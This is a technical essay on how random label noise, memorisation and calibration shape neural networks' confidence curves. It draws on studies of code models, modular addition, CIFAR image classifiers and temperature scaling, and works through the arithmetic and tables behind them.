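The LSTM, which processes a program token by token, and the GIN, which processes it as a graph, started from random weights. They are the same size, but the LSTM lost 36 percentage points to random noise and the GIN lost under 15. CodeBERT and UnixCoder, which have about 18 times as many parameters as either, lost about 2 points.

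Wang and colleagues also tracked the LSTM and CodeBERT through training with 50% random noise. The LSTM's training loss kept falling, while its accuracy on separate clean programs peaked around epoch 15 and then declined. Arpit and colleagues had seen the same rise and fall in image networks. CodeBERT reached its best accuracy within a few epochs and stayed there for many more, while its training loss fell only slowly.

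They attribute the difference to pre-training, in which CodeBERT and the other large networks had learned from a lot of unlabelled code. Since all of their large networks were pre-trained and none of their small ones were, this experiment can't separate the effects of size and pre-training either. At the least, a network that can memorise wrong labels won't necessarily do so soon.

### Confidence that returns at high noise rates

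Some of the bug-location curves fell as Rabin and colleagues added noise, then rose again at the highest noise rates. They also attributed this rise to memorisation, reasoning that a network with enough parameters can fit even very noisy labels and become confident again.

The way they planted the noise suggests a simpler explanation, although this is an inference and they didn't measure it. At a noise rate of 100%, every buggy program in the training set is labelled "no bug", so a network can fit those labels by always answering "no bug", without memorising thousands of programs. It would then give the same answer confidently on held-out programs, and be wrong about every buggy one.

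The same reasoning can explain the fall in confidence at intermediate rates. If half of the buggy programs are labelled "no bug" and half are labelled with the true location, and nothing about a program reveals which kind of label it has, a network that doesn't memorise can do no better than give each answer a probability of about 0.5. At 75%, "no bug" is the more common label for buggy programs, and confidence can start to recover.

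The search task is an even clearer case because it has only two labels, so replacing every label with a wrong one swaps them. Pairs of questions and code that match all get the label "no match", and the others all get "match". Learning the swapped labels takes the same knowledge as learning the original ones. A network that would be right 90% of the time after clean training could be right 10% of the time after the swap, with the same confidences. The sorted curve after the swap should therefore look roughly like the one after clean training.

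Wang and colleagues designed their experiment around this effect, keeping flip noise below 50% because above that a network would learn the wrong class as the true one. Consistent errors can do a lot of harm even below that limit. CodeBERT lost 12 percentage points with 40% flip noise but only 2 with 50% random noise.

Memorisation also doesn't easily explain why confidence would return on programs the network has never seen. Except where the same code appears in both the training and held-out sets, that confidence must come from something the network learned from other programs. One could check the predictions of the network trained at 100% noise. If it answers "no bug" for nearly all of the held-out buggy programs, it has learned the rule, but if it confidently gives a mixture of unrelated locations, the rule can't explain its confidence.

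A noise rate of 100% therefore means different things in different tasks. When the wrong names are random, no rule predicts them, so the network can fit them only by memorising. But a wrong label that is always "no bug", or always the other of two possible labels, is entirely predictable.

### Changing the programs instead of the labels

Rabin and colleagues also deleted statements from the training programs without changing the labels. This had little effect on the confidence curves, probably because the remaining statements still gave the network enough information to predict the label. For example, a method that compares two objects usually contains several comparisons, and its purpose is still clear when one is removed.

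In another version, they leaked the answer by including the label in the input program. This did change the confidence on held-out programs. During training, a network can get such examples right by finding the label and copying it, which is far easier than working out what the code does. The original held-out programs don't contain the label, so a network that relies on copying lacks its main clue.

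All the training labels in this experiment were correct, and the shortcut is a general rule that works on every program with a leaked answer. The curve changed because the training programs differed from the held-out ones in a way that affected the network's predictions. Other changed curves could have the same cause, so a change isn't evidence of memorisation specifically.

More recent work on code models changes the input at test time. Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, start from the idea that a memorised answer depends on the exact wording of the input, so a small change should make the model fail abruptly. They illustrate this with OpenAI's GPT-4o. As they increasingly altered the text, the model's ability to complete a Shakespeare poem dropped suddenly, while its performance on a BBC article too recent to be in its training data declined gradually.

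They define the memorisation advantage for an input x from the training data and its answer y as

|p(y | x) − p(y | x′)|

where x′ is a similar input that the model has not seen and p is the probability that the model produces the answer. Unlike confidence, this quantity concerns a particular answer, and it compares the model's response to an example with its response to a near copy.

Djiré and colleagues often can't know what was in a model's training data, so they estimate the effect from its outputs. They change each input in steps of increasing size, all small enough for a person to ignore, then collect several answers at each step and measure how far those answers are from the reference answer. The score is the largest drop in performance between one step and the next.

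The tests covered eight models and 19 datasets. StarCoder reached scores of up to 0.8 on some datasets, including APPS, a set of programming problems. This fits the idea behind the method, because StarCoder's training data included APPS. CVEFixes, a collection of security flaws that many researchers suspected had leaked into training data, scored below 0.1 for every model. Defects4J, a popular collection of bugs that was also suspected of leaking, scored between 0.2 and 0.4, while other bug-repair datasets scored between 0.5 and 0.8.

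Djiré and colleagues acknowledge that a high score can arise either because the model memorised the example or because it learned too little about the problem to handle any variation. Their method still has an advantage over the held-out curves because it tests whether the response depends on the exact example, whereas the curves show only how confidence is distributed over programs the network never trained on.

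### Why the original data can't be judged by their own curve

Rabin and colleagues warned that applying their result in reverse to the original data is circular. This would mean training a network on an ordinary dataset, plotting the sorted confidences and taking a flat curve as a sign that the network had memorised its training examples.

The experiment uses the network trained on the original data as its standard of healthy learning and compares the others with it, so it can't show that the original network is itself healthy. If that network had memorised a good part of its data from the start, its curve would still be the baseline. A flat curve on a new dataset is also difficult to interpret, since the task may be hard or its correct answers ambiguous.

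A noise rate of 0% also means only that the experimenters added no wrong labels. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that in some datasets for detecting security flaws, up to 70% of the programs labelled "vulnerable" might be mislabelled. In another dataset, Devign, researchers checked 70 such programs by hand and found that 20% had the wrong label.

People don't always agree on what counts as a wrong label. An earlier study applied fixed rules to a collection of Java methods and their descriptions and classed about 41% of the pairs as noise. Wang and colleagues asked six software engineering researchers to rate 100 of these pairs from 0 to 2. More than 80% of the pairs averaged above 1, which suggests that most of the descriptions were acceptable. This disagreement over how much noise the data already contained makes it hard to say how much a network at "25%" was really trained on.

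Other researchers do without a clean baseline by comparing examples within one training set, using the label as well as the prediction. The simplest method Wang and colleagues tried treats a training program as mislabelled if the trained network predicts a different label from the one given. With 50% random noise, removing these programs and retraining raised the LSTM's accuracy on clean test programs from 57% to 73%. The method often beat more elaborate ones. With 40% flip noise, the gain was just over 1 point, probably because the LSTM had learned to predict the flipped labels, so its predictions differed from them less often.

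In *MANTRA*, Zhao, Fard and Wu (2025) tracked the training loss of each example. They planted errors in 5%, 10% or 15% of the training examples and left the validation and test sets unchanged. Clean and wrongly labelled examples had different loss distributions in CodeBERT and CodeT5+, two smaller pre-trained networks, and in CodeLlama, which has seven billion parameters. The difference was less pronounced in StarCoder2 and Qwen2.5-Coder, two other models of about CodeLlama's size.

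For one task, describing code in words, they replaced some of the descriptions with randomly chosen tokens. These descriptions are meaningless as well as wrong, so a model trained on English should assign them low probability whatever the program does. A fluent description of the wrong program would be a harder test. Wang and colleagues found that methods which caught most planted errors in program labels did poorly on the errors that real datasets already contained.

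## Arithmetic with wrong labels: low confidence without memorisation

Unreliable training labels can lower a network's confidence on held-out samples, even if the network has memorised none of those labels. When the wrong labels are random, a short calculation gives the expected drop.

### The best prediction under random label noise

Suppose an experimenter replaces the labels of a fraction r of the training examples and draws each new label uniformly from the other K − 1 classes. For an example whose true class is clear, the label in the dataset is the true class with probability 1 − r and each wrong class with probability r/(K − 1). Call these probabilities qₖ. A network that doesn't memorise can't tell which examples have wrong labels, so it has to use one set of probabilities pₖ for both kinds. Its expected loss is

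−Σₖ qₖ · ln pₖ

and the best choice is pₖ = qₖ for every class. Raising pₖ slightly lowers the loss at the rate qₖ/pₖ, so if this ratio were higher for one class than for another, moving a little probability to the first would help. At the minimum the ratios are equal, and since the p's and the q's both add up to 1, they must be the same. With ten classes, this gives the following values.

| Noise rate | True class | Each other class | Confidence | Lowest expected loss |
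|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.028 | 0.75 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.056 | 0.50 | 1.79 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.25 | 2.21 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 2.20 |

This predictor has memorised nothing, yet its confidence on held-out samples falls at every step. Its accuracy stays at 100% until the noise rate reaches 90%, because the true class still has the highest probability, even when that probability is only 0.25. At a noise rate of 100%, the true class is the only one with zero probability, which fits the 0.5% test accuracy that Baygorrea and Gomes found on MNIST with every training label wrong.

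Real examples are often ambiguous. If the best predictor for clean labels gives class k a probability of cₖ, the best one under noise gives it

pₖ = (1 − r) · cₖ + r · (1 − cₖ)/(K − 1)

which moves every probability towards 1/K. With ten classes and a noise rate of 75%, the distance from 0.1 shrinks to a sixth of its original size. A sorted confidence curve that ran from 0.99 down to 0.30 would then run from 0.25 down to 0.13. At 100% every confidence lies between 0.10 and 0.111. The curve gets flatter as well as lower, again without any memorisation.

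Comparing the training loss with the floor in the table's last column is a more direct test of memorisation than confidence is. Over a large training set, a network can get its loss clearly below this floor only by fitting individual labels.

### Ten method names

These values apply to Java-Top10, one of the code datasets, which has 1,000 methods for each of ten names. Rabin and colleagues made each noisy label by replacing the original name with a different one drawn at random. Code2Seq's held-out curves flattened as the researchers added noise, but the curves of a network that memorised nothing would have flattened in the same order.

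We can't compare exact heights, because Rabin and colleagues plotted the curves without giving the values. Their scoring would also shift the heights. Averaging over all epochs would lower them, because the network has learned little in the earliest epochs. Averaging over tokens would raise them. For example, at a noise rate of 50%, the best prediction for a "toString" method gives "to" a probability of 0.5. None of the other nine names begins with "to", so "String" then gets a probability near 1, and the average is about 0.75.

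Rabin and colleagues explained the low confidence by arguing that confident wrong predictions would have incurred a very high loss during training. The loss would indeed have been higher. At a noise rate of 50%, giving the true name 0.99 and splitting the rest evenly gives an average loss of 3.41, compared with 1.79 for the best prediction. But only a network that gets its training labels wrong incurs this loss. A network that has memorised them can be highly confident on the training set without incurring it. The explanation therefore applies only to a network that has not memorised its labels.

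The training scores are better evidence of memorisation. Code2Vec's scores on its training set converged to nearly the same level with and without noise, and with random names it could only have done this by memorising. Code2Seq couldn't fit the noisy training sets completely, though it may have memorised part of them. So the curves changed least for Code2Vec, which showed the clearest evidence of memorisation, and flattened for Code2Seq, which struggled to memorise.

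Rabin and colleagues also report that at noise rates of 75% and above, the bug-location networks ended up marking every program as free of bugs. This supports the simpler explanation that some of them regained confidence because they had learned to give the same answer every time.

### Addition with a known rule

It is hard to tell what a code network has learned, because nobody can write down the exact rule that connects a method's body to its name. Modular addition avoids this problem because its rule is known. Liu and Lu took all 12,769 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 112 and trained networks to predict the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. They used half of the pairs for training, 20% for validation and 30% for testing. They replaced up to 80% of the training answers, each with one of the 112 wrong answers chosen at random, and left the validation and test answers correct.

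Each number had its own on/off input, so the input did not show that 4 is close to 5. The networks had between 17 and 4,097 hidden units and trained for 200,000 epochs.

Even at a noise rate of 80%, the correct answer remains by far the most common label for pairs with a given sum. The best prediction without memorising gives the correct answer a probability of 0.2 and each wrong answer 0.007. A network that had learned the rule and nothing else would therefore always choose the correct answer, but with a confidence of only 0.2.

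Networks too small to fit all the wrong labels behaved somewhat like this. They often predicted the correct answer even for training pairs with wrong labels, and Liu and Lu suggest that the networks lowered their probabilities to match the share of training labels their predictions matched. Test accuracy was worst near the size at which networks could just fit every training label. Beyond that size, networks fitted all the wrong labels, but their test accuracy held steady or improved and they became more confident about the test pairs.

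Liu and Lu use "confidence" to mean a low cross-entropy loss on the test pairs, so they measured the probability of the correct answer, not the largest probability the network gave to any answer. A confidently wrong network has a high loss, so the two measures agree only when the network is nearly always right. For such a network, a lower loss means higher confidence. At a noise rate of 30%, the best prediction without memorising has a test loss of 0.36, while a network that gives every correct answer a probability of 0.99 has a loss of 0.01.

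This is the opposite of what we would expect if low confidence were a sign of memorisation, because the networks that had memorised every wrong label were more confident. However, network size could explain part of the difference. Liu and Lu argue that, under the same limit on their weights, larger networks can raise the correct answer's logit further above the others, which would increase confidence whether or not they had memorised anything.

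In one variant, Liu and Lu's network used the same weights for both input numbers, so it had to give 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 the same answer. It couldn't fit random wrong labels that differed between the two orders, however large it was. When both orders had the same wrong label, it fitted all the labels once it was wide enough. Comparing confidence between these two cases in networks of the same size would test the effect of memorisation itself, but Liu and Lu's discussion of this variant is about accuracy.

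### Finding the rule inside the network

At high noise rates, a network's output can be mostly wrong although its weights contain the rule. To show this, Liu and Lu used a known solution to modular addition, in which hidden units represent the numbers as waves. For a frequency k, the network gives each possible answer c the score

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

The score is 1 when c is the correct answer. For a wrong answer it depends on the frequency k, and the scores for different frequencies largely cancel. The scores for all frequencies from 1 to 112 add up to 112 for the correct answer and −1 for each wrong answer.

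A hidden unit can contribute to this sum if it squares its input. Squaring the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b gives a result that includes their product. That product contains a wave in a + b, because 2 cos x cos y = cos(x + y) + cos(x − y). The unit's weights for a, b and c must share one frequency, and their phases, or starting points, must satisfy φₐ + φ_b = φ_c.

Most of Liu and Lu's networks used ReLU units, which replace negative inputs with zero, rather than units that square their inputs. ReLU networks have no exact solution of this kind, but they also develop wave-like weights. For every unit, Liu and Lu found the strongest frequency in the output weights, kept that wave in all three sets of weights and deleted everything else. With 80% of the training answers wrong, the filtered network was almost perfect on the test pairs. The deleted remainder, run as a separate network, still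 reproduced many of the wrong labels but did poorly on the test pairs.

The networks seem to have learned the rule before filtering. The filter forces each unit to be a pure wave, but it doesn't set the phases, and Liu and Lu found that the phases of the waves they kept already satisfied the equation approximately, though less closely at higher noise rates. The filter also improved networks trained on clean answers, so removing memorised labels isn't its only benefit.

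A cruder version worked on a transformer. The transformer had fitted all of its training labels, including the wrong ones, and got 76.8% of the test pairs right. Keeping only the 20 strongest frequencies in its output layer raised test accuracy to 87.8% and cut the share of wrong labels it reproduced to 36.8%.

### The same noisy labels, memorised or ignored

Networks trained on the same noisy labels don't all memorise them. Doshi, Das and colleagues (*To Grok or Not to Grok*, 2023) trained networks of 500 squaring units on addition modulo 97. The training set contained half the pairs, with 35% of their labels randomised. Without restraint on the weights, the networks fitted nearly all the training labels and still reached close to 100% accuracy on the test pairs.

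They then added weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training. With enough of it, test accuracy was 100% but training accuracy settled near 65%, because the networks gave the correct answers to the training pairs with wrong labels. These networks had first fitted the whole training set, including the wrong labels, and learned the rule later (a delay that researchers call grokking). Training accuracy fell suddenly from 100% when they stopped reproducing the wrong labels.

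A held-out accuracy near 100% therefore can't separate a network that has memorised every wrong label from one that has memorised none. In Doshi and colleagues' networks, the hidden units could. They measured how far a unit concentrates on a few frequencies with the inverse participation ratio,

IPR = Σⱼ |xⱼ|⁴ / (Σⱼ |xⱼ|²)²

where the xⱼ are the strengths of the frequencies in its weights. Four equal strengths give 0.25 and a single one gives 1. In a network that had both memorised and learned the rule, removing the units with the lowest ratios first reduced accuracy on the wrong labels and left test accuracy high. Removing those with the highest ratios first did the reverse.

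The rule and the memorised labels were less cleanly separated in Liu and Lu's ReLU networks. Removing whole units helped much less than filtering the frequencies within them, which suggests that many units contribute to both.

Doshi and colleagues also found that the outputs for training pairs with wrong labels had two peaks, one at the correct answer and one at the wrong label. Without weight decay, the wrong label's peak was higher. With moderate weight decay the two were similar, and with strong weight decay the correct answer's peak was much higher. Confidence, which reflects only the taller peak, would be lowest in the middle case, where the network had memorised some wrong labels but not others.

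Doshi and colleagues mostly trained with squared error, so these outputs weren't probabilities. They found similar behaviour with cross-entropy, but the networks needed much more regularisation to ignore the wrong labels, and only a narrow range of weight decay worked.

### When wrong labels come first

Many methods for training on noisy data rely on networks fitting correct labels before wrong ones. *ChronoSelect* (2025) describes how these methods treat an example as probably correctly labelled if its loss stays small. Liu and Lu found that networks learning modular addition fitted the wrong labels first, with a larger gap at lower noise rates. They used the whole dataset at every training step.

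Their explanation compares how much one step helps an average example of each kind. Let g_c and g_w be the gradients of the total loss on the correctly and wrongly labelled examples. For a small step, the average improvement on the wrongly labelled ones is proportional to

g_w · (g_c + g_w) / n_w

where n_w is their number, and the formula for the others is analogous. At the start of training the two gradients partly opposed each other, but both kinds of example improved, and the wrongly labelled ones improved more per example. When each step uses the whole dataset, every wrong label pushes at every step. With small batches, a step that helps the network memorise the wrong labels in one batch does little for those in the next.

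There may be a simpler reason why the correct labels had no head start. Until a network has learned the rule, it has to fit each correct answer individually, just as it does each wrong one.

Liu and Lu report the same reversal on MNIST, using a three-layer network and the full training set at every step. The reversal lasted one epoch, which was a single step. The table shows how often the network predicted the label in the dataset. The last column is the calculated rate at which it would match the wrong labels by chance.

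| Noise rate | Epoch | Correctly labelled | Wrongly labelled | Wrong labels by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 2.86% | 10.87% | 10.79% |
| 5% | 2 | 46.29% | 6.47% | 5.97% |
| 20% | 1 | 2.89% | 10.75% | 10.79% |
| 20% | 2 | 48.09% | 5.71% | 5.77% |

After the first step, the network got fewer than 3% of the correctly labelled digits right, which is worse than guessing. If it did equally badly on the wrongly labelled digits, it put about 97% of them in a wrong class, and a randomly chosen wrong label matches that class one time in nine. These chance matches account for almost all of the 10.8%, so the MNIST figures aren't evidence that the network had fitted any wrong labels. In modular addition, chance would give less than 1%, so it can't explain a network that goes on to fit all the wrong labels.

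Batch size seems to affect how much a network memorises. Doshi and colleagues found that smaller batches made their networks more likely to give the correct answers to wrongly labelled pairs, even without weight decay.

### The right answer in a language model's middle layers

In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) found that small language models follow the usual order, learning the general rule before memorising the wrong labels. They trained a four-layer transformer, in batches of 2,048, on 40,000 sums of two four-digit numbers. For 5% of the sums, the answer given in training was wrong in every digit. By step 4,000 the model gave the correct first digit for nearly all of these sums, although it had never seen their correct answers. After step 5,000 it began to switch to the wrong answers. By the end of training it had memorised almost all of the wrong answers and was still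 nearly perfect on new sums.

Either the batches or the task may explain why the order differs from Liu and Lu's. Du and colleagues don't claim that learning the rule always comes first, and they cite grokking as a counterexample.

They then checked whether the model still worked out the correct answer on a sum such as 3536 + 4028, for which it had memorised 6108 instead of 7564. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the numbers in an earlier layer and reads off the resulting digit. At the second-to-last layer, this gave the correct first digit for about 50% of the memorised sums and the wrong digit from training for about 10%. At the last layer, it gave the correct digit for about 0% and the wrong digit from training for about 100%. They saw the same two stages in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a larger model that they retrained from scratch on this task.

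Finding the correct answer inside a model doesn't show that the model uses it. Du and colleagues tested whether it does with a second task, in which a model had to combine two facts, such as who Adam's mentor is and whom that mentor has a crush on. Some training questions had the wrong final name, which the model could memorise without identifying the mentor. But when the researchers erased the mentor's identity from the middle layers, the model became worse at producing the memorised wrong names, though its performance fell less than on new questions.

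In the addition model, the memorised answers depended on small changes in individual hidden units. After the model memorised 6108, the most influential unit's activity on that sum dropped from 2.07 to 0.18, while its pattern of activity across other sums stayed much the same. Restoring the units' earlier activity brought accuracy on new sums back to 100% and sharply weakened the memorised answers.

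Confidence is measured only at the last layer, so it would not show what earlier layers computed. A model that outputs a memorised wrong answer with high probability may have computed the correct answer one layer earlier.

### Label noise that reappears in held-out errors

When a minority of labels are randomly wrong, the best prediction is still the majority label, but networks that fit the wrong labels often repeat such errors on new examples. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, sorted CIFAR-10 into two classes, animals and objects, and changed the label of 30% of the training cats to "object", which made only 3% of all the labels wrong. They trained a large image network until it fitted every training label. On test images, it classified about 30% of the cats as objects and made few extra mistakes on other animals, even though no training label identified the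 cats.

A network that memorised nothing would have classified every clear cat as an animal, since 70% of the training cats had that label. Nakkiran and Bansal also varied the share of one CIFAR-10 class that they relabelled as another. The network's test errors rose roughly in line with that share, whereas the best prediction would switch abruptly at 50%. When they gave each class its own random pattern of wrong labels, the test errors followed those patterns too.

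They call this distributional generalisation and conjecture that

(L(x), f(x)) ≈ (L(x), y)

for networks that fit their training sets completely. Here f(x) is the prediction, y is the noisy label, and L(x) is any grouping of the inputs that the same kind of network could learn if someone labelled it. The two sides should agree as distributions. If 30% of the cats have the label "object", about 30% of new cats should get that prediction, though nothing fixes which ones.

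A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training example, shows how this could happen. If 30% of the cats have a wrong label, a new cat has about a 30% chance of being most similar to one of them and getting its wrong label. Nakkiran and Bansal proved the conjecture for this classifier under mild conditions.

Combining the votes of many networks largely removes the effect. Nakkiran and Bansal give the example of a training set in which 20% of the dogs are relabelled as cats. They expect that if many networks, each trained on a separate noisy sample, classified the same test dog, about 20% would call it a cat, so a majority vote should call it a dog. The share of networks that vote for the true class therefore approximates 1 − r, the probability that the best single predictor would assign to that class. Stopping training early also reduces the effect, because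 the network hasn't yet fitted the wrong labels in the training set.

Nakkiran and Bansal looked only at predicted classes, not confidence, but their result suggests that held-out errors can contain evidence missing from a confidence curve. The table shows three idealised networks trained with 30% random wrong labels.

| Network | Wrong training labels predicted | Held-out accuracy | Held-out confidence |
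|---|---|---|---|
| Learns the rule, memorises nothing | 0% | 100% | 0.70 |
| Memorises, but keeps to the rule on new examples | 100% | 100% | near 1 |
| Memorises, and repeats the noise on new examples | 100% | 70% | may also be near 1 |

A network has probably fitted individual labels if it repeats the planted errors on held-out samples at the planted rate and nothing would lead a network without memory to make those errors.

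A network can memorise wrong labels without making such errors. In modular addition, Doshi and colleagues' unrestrained networks fitted their wrong labels and still answered nearly every new pair correctly. Networks can learn the correct sum from clean labels, so the sum should count as a grouping L, and the conjecture would then predict errors on new pairs at roughly the noise rate. Nakkiran and Bansal limit their claim to "natural" data and say that they can't yet specify exactly where it holds. The results may differ because a mislabelled cat photograph resembles many other cat photographs and can mislead the network about them, whereas 3 + 5 has no close neighbours for a wrong answer to affect once the network represents the numbers as waves.

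## Networks that grow surer of their mistakes: calibration and the scale of confidence

Scaling up all of a network's logits raises its confidence without changing its predictions. Training can scale up the logits in this way, which raises the whole sorted confidence curve even though the network has not learned or memorised anything new.

### Why confidence keeps rising

Suppose training multiplies all of a network's logits by a factor β. As β increases, the loss on an example with label y changes at the rate

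(p₁z₁ + p₂z₂ + … + p_K z_K) − z_y

As a network's logits are scaled up together, its cross-entropy loss on an example changes at a rate equal to the average logit, weighted by the network's probabilities, minus the logit of the given label. An average can't exceed the largest value, so the rate is negative whenever the network predicts the given label. Once a network predicts every training label, scaling up its logits is enough to keep lowering its training loss.

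On held-out samples, larger logits help when the prediction is right and hurt when it is wrong. The table shows the effect of doubling the logits of an example with three classes.

| Logits | Confidence | Loss if right | Loss if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0 | 0.79 | 0.24 | 2.24 |
| 4, 0, 0 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 4.04 |

Doubling the logits lowers the loss by 0.20 on a right prediction and raises it by 1.80 on a wrong one. If all held-out samples had these logits, doubling them would raise the average loss if more than about 10% of the predictions were wrong, without changing accuracy.

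*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proved that this growth never stops for a linear classifier trained on data it can separate perfectly. The size of the weights grows with the logarithm of the number of training steps, while their direction, which determines the predictions, converges. If the final classifier gets even one held-out sample wrong, the held-out loss eventually grows at the same logarithmic rate.

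Soudry and colleagues saw the same pattern in an image network trained on CIFAR-10 without weight decay. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the held-out loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18, although the held-out error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. The pattern is clearest in the last 2,000 epochs, when the training error was already zero and the held-out error stayed at 8.9%, but the held-out loss still rose from 1.01 to 1.18. They argue that such a rise reflects only the growth of the weights, and that the classifier may even be improving.

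### Measuring calibration

A network is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the predictions it makes with a confidence of 0.8 are right. It is overconfident if fewer are right and underconfident if more are. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, researchers group the predictions into bins by confidence and average the mismatch:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/n) · |accuracy in bin m − mean confidence in bin m|

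Here nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m and n is the total. Suppose 60 of 100 predictions have a mean confidence of 0.95 and 90% are right, while the other 40 have a mean confidence of 0.60 and 50% are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07. *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) warns that this estimate is unreliable because it depends on the choice of bins, so small differences in ECE mean little.

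A sorted confidence curve can't show whether a network is calibrated, because it leaves out which predictions were right. But its mean height can be compared with the network's accuracy. A mean of 0.9 is appropriate if the network gets 90% of the samples right, but much too high if it gets 70% right.

### Image classifiers in 2017 and 2020

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) drew attention to this problem. It compared LeNet, a five-layer image network from 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet. Both were trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its confidence exceeded its accuracy by a wide margin, and its ECE was 16.53%.

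Guo and colleagues also followed a variant of the ResNet through training. At epoch 250 they cut the size of the training steps by a factor of ten, and both the held-out error and the held-out loss immediately dropped. The loss then climbed again while the error fell from 29% to 27%. They concluded that large networks do overfit, but in their probabilities instead of their predicted classes.

Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, examined which samples cause the rise in held-out loss. They trained a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs and recorded the held-out loss separately for correctly and incorrectly classified samples. The average loss rose after epoch 150, when they first reduced the step size. The loss on correctly classified samples kept falling, so the misclassified ones accounted for the whole increase. The entropy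 of the predictions fell in both groups, so the network was becoming surer of both its mistakes and its correct answers.

The network reached 100% accuracy on the training set by epoch 300. Over the next 50 epochs, examples moved from lower confidence bins into the highest one. The network already predicted all of these examples correctly, so a higher training curve at epoch 350 is not evidence that it had fitted more labels.

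Mukhoti and colleagues also trained a classifier with only two weights, far too few to memorise its 4,000 training points one by one. The points formed clusters in two classes, and 10% of the labels were wrong. The researchers trained the classifier once with cross-entropy and once with focal loss, which multiplies the cross-entropy by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the classifier assigns to the given label and γ is a setting. This factor shrinks as p approaches 1, so examples the classifier already fits confidently contribute little to the loss, and the weights grow less.

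Both versions had the same boundary between the classes. The cross-entropy version made nearly all of its mistakes with a confidence above 0.9, while the other was much less confident. Some of these mistakes may have been correct predictions scored against wrong labels, since the test set apparently contained some. Even so, the two versions differed greatly in confidence while making the same predictions and memorising nothing. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) likewise reports that logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, can be overconfident even with few parameters and plenty of data.

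### Temperature can change the order of examples

Guo and colleagues corrected most of the ResNet's miscalibration by dividing every logit by a single number, the temperature T, before applying softmax. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence and one below 1 raises it, but the largest logit stays the largest, so the predicted classes and accuracy don't change. On CIFAR-100, this correction cut the 110-layer ResNet's ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%.

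To choose T, one minimises the cross-entropy on labelled examples held out from training. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that this method fails if the network classifies all of these examples correctly. The loss then keeps falling as T approaches 0, which would push every confidence to 1. A network can get every example in a small sample right by luck, and the method then increases overconfidence instead of reducing it.

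Changing the temperature doesn't change the order of the classes within an example, but it can change the order of the examples by confidence. This can happen with two examples and three classes.

| Logits | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0 | 0.787 | 0.576 |
| 2, 1, −5 | 0.731 | 0.611 |

The first example has the higher confidence at T = 1 and the lower one at T = 2. The reason is visible in another way of writing confidence, which *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) uses:

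confidence = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ/T))

The sum runs over the classes the network did not predict, and dⱼ is how far class j's logit is below the largest. In the first example, two classes are each 2 below. In the second, one class is 1 below and the other is too far below to matter much. At low temperatures the closest competitor largely determines the confidence, while at higher temperatures the number of competitors matters more. With two classes there is only one gap, so changing the temperature can't change the order of the examples.

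*Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example in which changing the temperature changes how three images rank by confidence. From most to least confident, the order is B, A, C at a temperature of 0.3, A, B, C at 1, and A, C, B at 3. A researcher who inspects a network's least confident examples for signs of memorisation could therefore pick different examples depending on the scale of the network's logits.

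How much temperature scaling changes the ranking of inputs by confidence depends on the temperature, T. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* argues that very few inputs change places when T has its best-calibrated value. *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026) describes a larger effect at a much higher temperature. Across ten networks, the chance that a correct prediction had higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.841 to 0.789 as T rose from 1 to about 15, with most of the drop before T reached 10. The best temperatures for Mukhoti and colleagues' cross-entropy networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were between 2.1 and 2.8, so the ranking probably changes less there.

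### Training settings that move the curve

Weight decay limits the size of the weights and therefore of the logits. Guo and colleagues found that increasing weight decay continued to improve the calibration of a 110-layer ResNet well past the point of best accuracy. Deeper and wider networks were worse calibrated, as were networks with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network to make training easier. Guo and colleagues do not claim to have identified the causes.

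Label smoothing lowers the training target for the given label from 1 to 1 − α and divides α equally among the other classes. With α = 0.05 and ten classes, the targets are 0.95 and 0.0056. These are also the best predictions for a network that memorises nothing when 5% of the labels are randomly wrong. Label smoothing can therefore lower a confidence curve in the same way as label noise, even if every training label is correct.

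Mixup, another common method, trains the network on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportions. For an image that is 70% dog and 30% frog, the loss is lowest when the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.7, so mixup also discourages probabilities near 1. Carrell cites work from 2019 in which mixup improved calibration.

Mukhoti and colleagues found that such choices can make networks with about the same accuracy differ widely in calibration. The table shows their results for 50-layer ResNets trained on clean labels. For focal loss, they set γ to 5 when the probability of the given label was below 0.2 and to 3 otherwise.

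| Dataset | Training loss | Held-out error | ECE | Best temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 4.95% | 4.35% | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Label smoothing | 5.29% | 2.96% | 0.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Focal loss | 4.98% | 1.55% | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy | 23.30% | 17.52% | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Label smoothing | 23.43% | 7.81% | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Focal loss | 23.22% | 4.50% | 1.1 |

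On CIFAR-10, the cross-entropy network needed a temperature of 2.5 to correct its overconfidence, while the one with label smoothing was slightly underconfident. Someone who saw only their sorted curves could easily mistake the difference for an effect of the training data.

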